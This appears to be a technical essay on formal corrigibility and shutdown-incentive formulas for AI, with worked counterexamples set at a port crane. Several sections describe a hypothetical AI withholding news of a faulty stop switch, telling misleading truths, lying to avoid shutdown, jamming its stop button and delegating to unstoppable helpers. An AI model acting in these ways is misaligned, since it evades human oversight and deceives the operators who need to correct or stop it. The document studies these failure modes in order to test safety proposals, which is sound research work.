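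This follows from the third weight gap, which makes the smallest impact penalty outweigh the task's whole range. The designer could choose test goals that loading doesn't affect, but real damage must still affect them, and the theorem doesn't include a method for finding such goals. Nayebi mentions a version that ignores impact below a threshold. A threshold of ½ would let the crane load again, but would also let it flatten the fence.

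Deference can also leave no time for the task. In the game, asking takes no time. But if each answer takes three minutes and the AI needs approval for 200 crane moves, waiting for answers would fill a ten-hour shift. The AI would still ask, because no amount of loading can outweigh acting without permission.

### True statements and a working switch

Suppose the cable to the stop button is fraying and the switch works only nine times in ten. If the AI tells the operator and she mends the cable at once, the probability that the switch works rises by 0.1. U₂ penalises changes to this probability in either direction, so the AI loses 0.7 points. It loses nothing by staying silent, which counts as truthful. The AI therefore has a reason not to mention the cable, whereas under the indifference designs it was merely given no reason to do so. Nayebi chose to preserve access to the switch instead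 of maximising it, partly so that the AI wouldn't accumulate options, but the same choice discourages repairs.

The suggested test goal about the AI's own values has a similar effect. If the AI truthfully reports a fault in its task reward and the operator corrects the fault, the report has changed the AI's values compared with doing nothing, so the AI gets a penalty for helping her.

The ranking also has a flaw at the second term, because none of the three conditions sets a minimum for α₂ beyond its place in the order. According to the proof, waiting never disables the switch, but an approved action might damage it. Suppose the AI asks to drag a load across the cable, and the operator approves without knowing it will lower the switch's reliability from 1 to 0.9. The AI loses 0.7 points on U₂ and can gain a full point on the task. A fourth weight gap would fix this, as would including the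 switch among the test goals and recalculating c.

A truthful AI can still manipulate people by choosing which truths to tell. Nayebi acknowledges in his proof that a true message can omit crucial information, and he relies on the low-impact term to block misleading truths that lead to irreversible outcomes. That term can still allow misleading truths that cause reversible harm. The last step of the proof even has the AI choose whichever permitted true message earns the highest task score, given how the human will respond.

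Suppose loading is worth 1 point and refusal 0, and neither affects the test goals. Saying "the ship sails at noon" gets the operator's approval 90 per cent of the time, and saying "the wind is rising" gets it 20 per cent of the time. Both statements are true, but the AI mentions only the ship. Leaving out the wind would serve the operator well only if the task reward captured exactly what she wants.

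### Imperfect measurements

According to the abstract, the guarantee survives if the AI learns each term to a small *mean-squared error*, the average of the squared mistakes. The theorems require more, because they limit the largest mistake in the combined score in any situation. Suppose the learned score for acting without asking is 20 points too high in one situation out of 100,000, and correct everywhere else. The mean-squared error is only 0.004. But in that one situation, acting without asking appears to score 17 points, more than the 16.5 for honest loading, so the AI acts without asking. An AI that can steer towards such situations would have a reason to do so.

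Even small errors in all five terms use up the margins. If each term is off by at most 0.01, the combined score can be off by 0.29, and the bound for one round becomes 3.2 × 4 × 0.29 = 3.7. This bound is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. With c still at ½, the best possible weights lower the bound only to about 77 per cent. The AI may fail much less often than that, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

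### More than one round

The condition on the margins in Theorem 3 is very strict. The weakest margin is smaller than α₄, while the largest score for a round also includes three bigger weights. The inequalities require γ to be below 1/11, so the AI must care less than a tenth as much about the next round as about this one. Nayebi gives a limit of 1/3 in the best case, apparently without counting how much the other weights must grow when α₄ does. For larger values of γ, he suggests *reward clipping*, which caps the rewards, but he doesn't show that the margins would still hold.

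A low γ also makes the last factor in the error bound grow more than elevenfold with each round. Over ten rounds, it exceeds 2.5 billion.

Without the limit on γ, the AI can have an incentive to lie to prevent a shutdown. An AI that makes none of the three moves gets 0 for deference, which presumably includes an AI that has been shut down. Suppose γ is 0.9, the operator is about to stop the crane for good, and one lie would change her mind. Lying loses the AI 12 points, but it can then ask honestly in every later round and collect 10 points for deference each time, for a discounted total of up to 90. The AI therefore lies so that it can keep deferring. Giving the deference reward after a shutdown as well would remove this particular incentive.

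The other two parts of Theorem 3 guarantee little. The probability that the control meter ever passes λ is at most e^(−λ²/2T), which is 98.8 per cent when λ is one half and T is ten rounds. The guarantee of benefit requires the lowest expected task score in any safe round to be at least B, the highest possible score, so that score must equal B and the formula allows no error. Assuming that a stopped AI is worth 0 to people, rather than up to B, would make this part useful again.

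The AI's obedience comes from the rules of the game. U₁ rewards the AI for asking, whatever the answer, and the rules switch the AI off when the human says "off". The rules also make new agents corrigible by copying the five terms into them. A designer using the framework for a real crane would have to build both mechanisms, and the theorems don't cover how to do that.

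## Testing a new formula step by step

Most of the counterexamples above use worlds small enough to work out on paper, so anyone proposing a new formula can look for similar ones before others do. Each of the following steps exposes a flaw in at least one earlier formula.

1. Write down what the AI can observe when it acts. Harms let his AI see both the operator's face and her order, then reasoned as if it would use only the order. Do the same for the principal, because, as Garber and colleagues point out, earlier theory about off switches assumed that people know everything the AI knows.

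2. Build a world with two or three outcomes. Include two value functions with different favourites and one outcome that both of them rate badly. Turner needed only three states to rule out fixed rewards on final states.

3. Find the maximiser exactly instead of guessing. With two possible faces, two orders and three outcomes, a policy assigns one outcome to each of four combinations. That makes 3⁴ = 81 policies, and a short program can score them all. Harms compared several kinds of servant by hand and missed the policy that beats them.

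4. Check what the maximiser does in the case that will really occur, where the principal asks for what she wants. In Harms's original formula, pairs of matching values always contributed 0, so nothing in those cases counted against ruin.

5. For every term with a minus sign, ask what the AI could do to lower it. Holtman's agent could raise its compensation by spoiling the imagined future whose value the balancing term subtracts. A number that the AI can't affect is safe to subtract.

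6. Change the baseline. Compare the AI with one that is off, one that has been idle all day and one that goes idle only now, and vary how long the comparison runs. Under non-obstruction, an AI that kills everyone can pass or fail depending on whether the period is a month or a year.

7. Try an AI that obeys in reverse. Turner's measure of control over the AI's policy gives it full marks. Carey and Everitt's manipulative chatbot also does the opposite of what people ask, yet it counts as shutdown aligned.

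8. Try an AI that obeys and then does harm. The formula in *Stop button* gives a high score to an AI that shuts down while its drones go on killing people.

9. Try an AI that delegates. Utility indifference gives an AI no reason to avoid building a helper that ignores the stop button.

10. Add a second time step and let the principal change her mind. Carey and Everitt suggest asking whether the AI would still obey her then, as a simple test of whether she is in control. Harms's average over time fails because a shutdown leaves her later selves without an obedient AI.

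11. Add a second person. When Yang and colleagues had an assistant maximise one person's empowerment, it sometimes blocked another person's way.

### Harms's second repair

Harms suggested two repairs after he found that his formula rewards ruin. The simpler one drops the subtracted term. The other keeps it but adds a third layer of sampled values, written v*:

power = E[v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v*, v′))].

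As before, the first input of f is what the AI reads in the operator's face, and the second is what her order expresses. The two are now independent in both terms, so a match between them provides no information. Harms believed that this would keep the AI from gaining anything useful from the principal's values, but he gave no numbers. The calculations below are all new, and nobody has reviewed them.

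This test uses the same crane and the same two kinds of value function as before. The obedient crane gets 1 in the first term and an average of 0.5 in the second, so it scores 0.5. The ruinous crane, which wrecks the port whenever face and order agree, gets 0 in the first term and −0.25 in the second, so it scores 0.25. The old counterexample no longer works, and a maximiser obeys an operator who asks for what she wants.

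### What the subtraction rewards

The fifth step exposes the flaw. Each combination of face and order is equally likely in both terms, so we can score each one separately. Suppose the order expresses the values u and the crane brings about the outcome d. The first term then adds u(d), and the second subtracts the average value of d over all the sampled value functions:

score of d = u(d) − E[v(d)].

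The face no longer appears in the formula, so Harms was right that the crane gains nothing by reading it. But the crane can still raise its score by choosing an outcome that people with other values hate. With two equally likely value functions, the score is half the difference between the two ratings. Here are five things the crane might do when the operator signals "run".

| What the crane does | Value if you want it running | Value if you want it stopped | Score |
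|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Stops | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Wrecks the port | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Runs and floods the quay | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0.5 |
| Runs and jams its stop button for good | 0.5 | −1 | 0.75 |

The crane that makes itself impossible to stop gets the highest score. The operator gets 0.5 instead of 1, but this loss lowers the score less than the anger of people who wanted the crane stopped raises it. If she signals "stop", the highest score goes to a crane that stops and burns out its motor so that nobody can start it again. In general, an outcome that people who wanted the opposite rate at −1 beats the operator's favourite as long as she rates it above 0.

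The flood lowers both ratings by 0.9, so the difference between them does not change. Damage that everyone minds equally therefore has no effect on the formula's result, provided that the crane also carries out the order.

The crane also goes back to wrecking the port if it can't carry out the order. Suppose its motor has failed and the operator signals "run". Standing still scores −0.5 because it pleases the people who wanted the crane stopped, while wrecking the port scores 0, which is higher.

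These problems remain when the signal is imperfect. If the operator gives the wrong signal one time in ten, every score in the table shrinks by a fifth and the ranking stays the same. If people would give the same order whatever their values, every outcome scores 0, including the wrecked port.

The algebra also shows that, with the third layer, the second repair gives the same score as the original formula for an AI that ignores the operator's face. The spiteful crane, which defeated the original formula even when the AI couldn't see the operator's face, therefore defeats the second repair too.

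### The remaining tests

An AI that does the opposite of what it is told scores −0.5, so the formula passes that test. A crane that delegates by starting a second, unstoppable crane before the operator gives an order scores 0, because the outcome no longer depends on what she says. If it waits until she says "run", and people rate the result as they rate the jammed button, it scores 0.75. The original formula has the same flaw. It seemed to discourage unstoppable helpers only because, in the world used to test it, people who wanted the crane stopped had no outcome worse than a running crane.

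For the second time step, suppose the operator gives one order an hour for two hours. Her values are sampled afresh each hour and rate only that hour's outcome. A crane that has jammed its button or burned out its motor scores 0 in the next hour, because it can no longer respond to her.

| What the crane does | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys in both hours | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Makes the first order permanent | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
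| Obeys, then makes the second order permanent | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 |

A crane that gives both hours equal weight behaves well until the last hour. If it gives the second hour less than a third as much weight as the first, it makes the first order permanent. Harms's remedy of giving most of the weight to the present therefore leads the crane to make an order permanent sooner.

The next step adds a manager who wants the crane stopped while the operator wants it running. If the crane only obeys the operator, the operator gets 1 and the manager gets 0. If it also jams the button, the operator gets 0.5 and the manager gets −1. Both would prefer that the crane only obey the operator, but the formula gives a higher score to jamming the button as well.

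The first repair avoids all of this in the same small world. It scores only u(d), so running gets 1, which is higher than any other outcome in the table. Jamming the button gets 0.5 and flooding the quay gets 0.1. The repair still has the problem with ambiguous orders that worried Harms, but this world can't show it because both of its signals are clear.

### The formulas compared

A "fail" in the next table means that, in at least one small world, the formula scores a plainly bad policy at least as high as a plainly good one. A "pass" means that it ranked the policies correctly in the cases tried so far, and a dash means that nobody has examined the combination closely enough to say. The "Real case" column shows step 4, and the other columns show steps 6 to 11.

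| Formula | Real case | Baseline | Reverse | Obeys, then harms | Delegates | Second time step | Second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward on final states | – | Fail | – | – | – | Fail | – |
| Balancing term | – | Fail | Pass | – | Fail | Pass | – |
| Corrigibility transformation | Pass | Fail | – | – | Pass | Pass | – |
| Non-obstruction | – | Fail | Pass | Pass | – | – | – |
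| Human power | – | – | – | – | – | Fail | Fail |
| Control over the AI's policy | Fail | – | Fail | Fail | – | Fail | Fail |
| Counterfactual stop score | Fail | – | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | – |
| Shutdown instructability | – | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | – | – |
| Sampled values, original | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Sampled values, first repair | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | – |
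| Sampled values, second repair | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Five ranked terms | – | Fail | – | – | – | Fail | – |

Some formulas pass a test only under certain conditions. The reward in *Corrigibility Transformation*, for example, passes only if the agent is myopic, refusing carries no penalty, and the list of actions that create incorrigible agents is complete.

A few entries follow from short calculations. The score in *Stop button* gives 0 in both hypothetical worlds to a crane that runs when the operator presses the button and stands idle when she doesn't. Non-obstruction also rejects this crane, since an operator who wants it stopped would do better with it off. Both repairs of the sampled-values formula change only the measure of power, so they keep the similarity factor and its troublesome baseline. They also keep the average over time, which still gives the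 AI a reason to ignore a shutdown order.

The number of fails is a poor way to rank the formulas. The sampled-values formula has so many fails partly because Harms and his readers examined it closely. The human power score has only two because most of its row is empty. The five ranked terms also have many dashes, partly because the rules of Nayebi's game, rather than the score, guarantee shutdown and corrigible successors.

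### Small worlds and large ones

The second repair passes in a world with three outcomes and fails when we add a fourth. The repair that subtracts only half of the second term also fails as the number of value functions grows. Passing in any finite series of small worlds therefore doesn't prove that a formula will pass in a larger one. A tester can look for the point of failure by adding outcomes and value functions one at a time, and should always include an outcome that one value function rates moderately high and the others rate very low.

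A proof can cover every world that meets its assumptions, as Holtman's does for the balancing term, but someone then has to check whether the real world meets them. Nayebi proved that no algorithm can do this for every agent.

Tests in small worlds can also miss problems that depend on details the builder left out. The crane examples treat "stopped" as a single outcome. Carey and Everitt describe an ideal shutdown as one in which the AI stops influencing the world and responsibly returns control to the user. An AI running an electricity network can't do this by switching itself off at once. If "stopped" is a single outcome, a formula could pass all eleven steps and still reward a shutdown that blacks out a city.

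Training also may not produce the exact maximiser. With a thousand value functions, each with its own favourite outcome, the second repair gives the obedient crane 0.999 and the crane that wrecks the port on a match 0.998. That margin of 0.001 is half the margin under the first repair. A tester should therefore record by how much the best acceptable policy outscores the best unacceptable one, and whether that margin shrinks as the world grows.

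A failure is more informative than a success if a real AI could face a similar choice. Carey and Everitt argue that handling a single shutdown request is probably key to solving the general problem, partly because an AI that has shut down is unlikely to resist further corrections. In 2023 they wrote that no algorithm had yet given AI systems a reason to accept correction across plausible toy examples.
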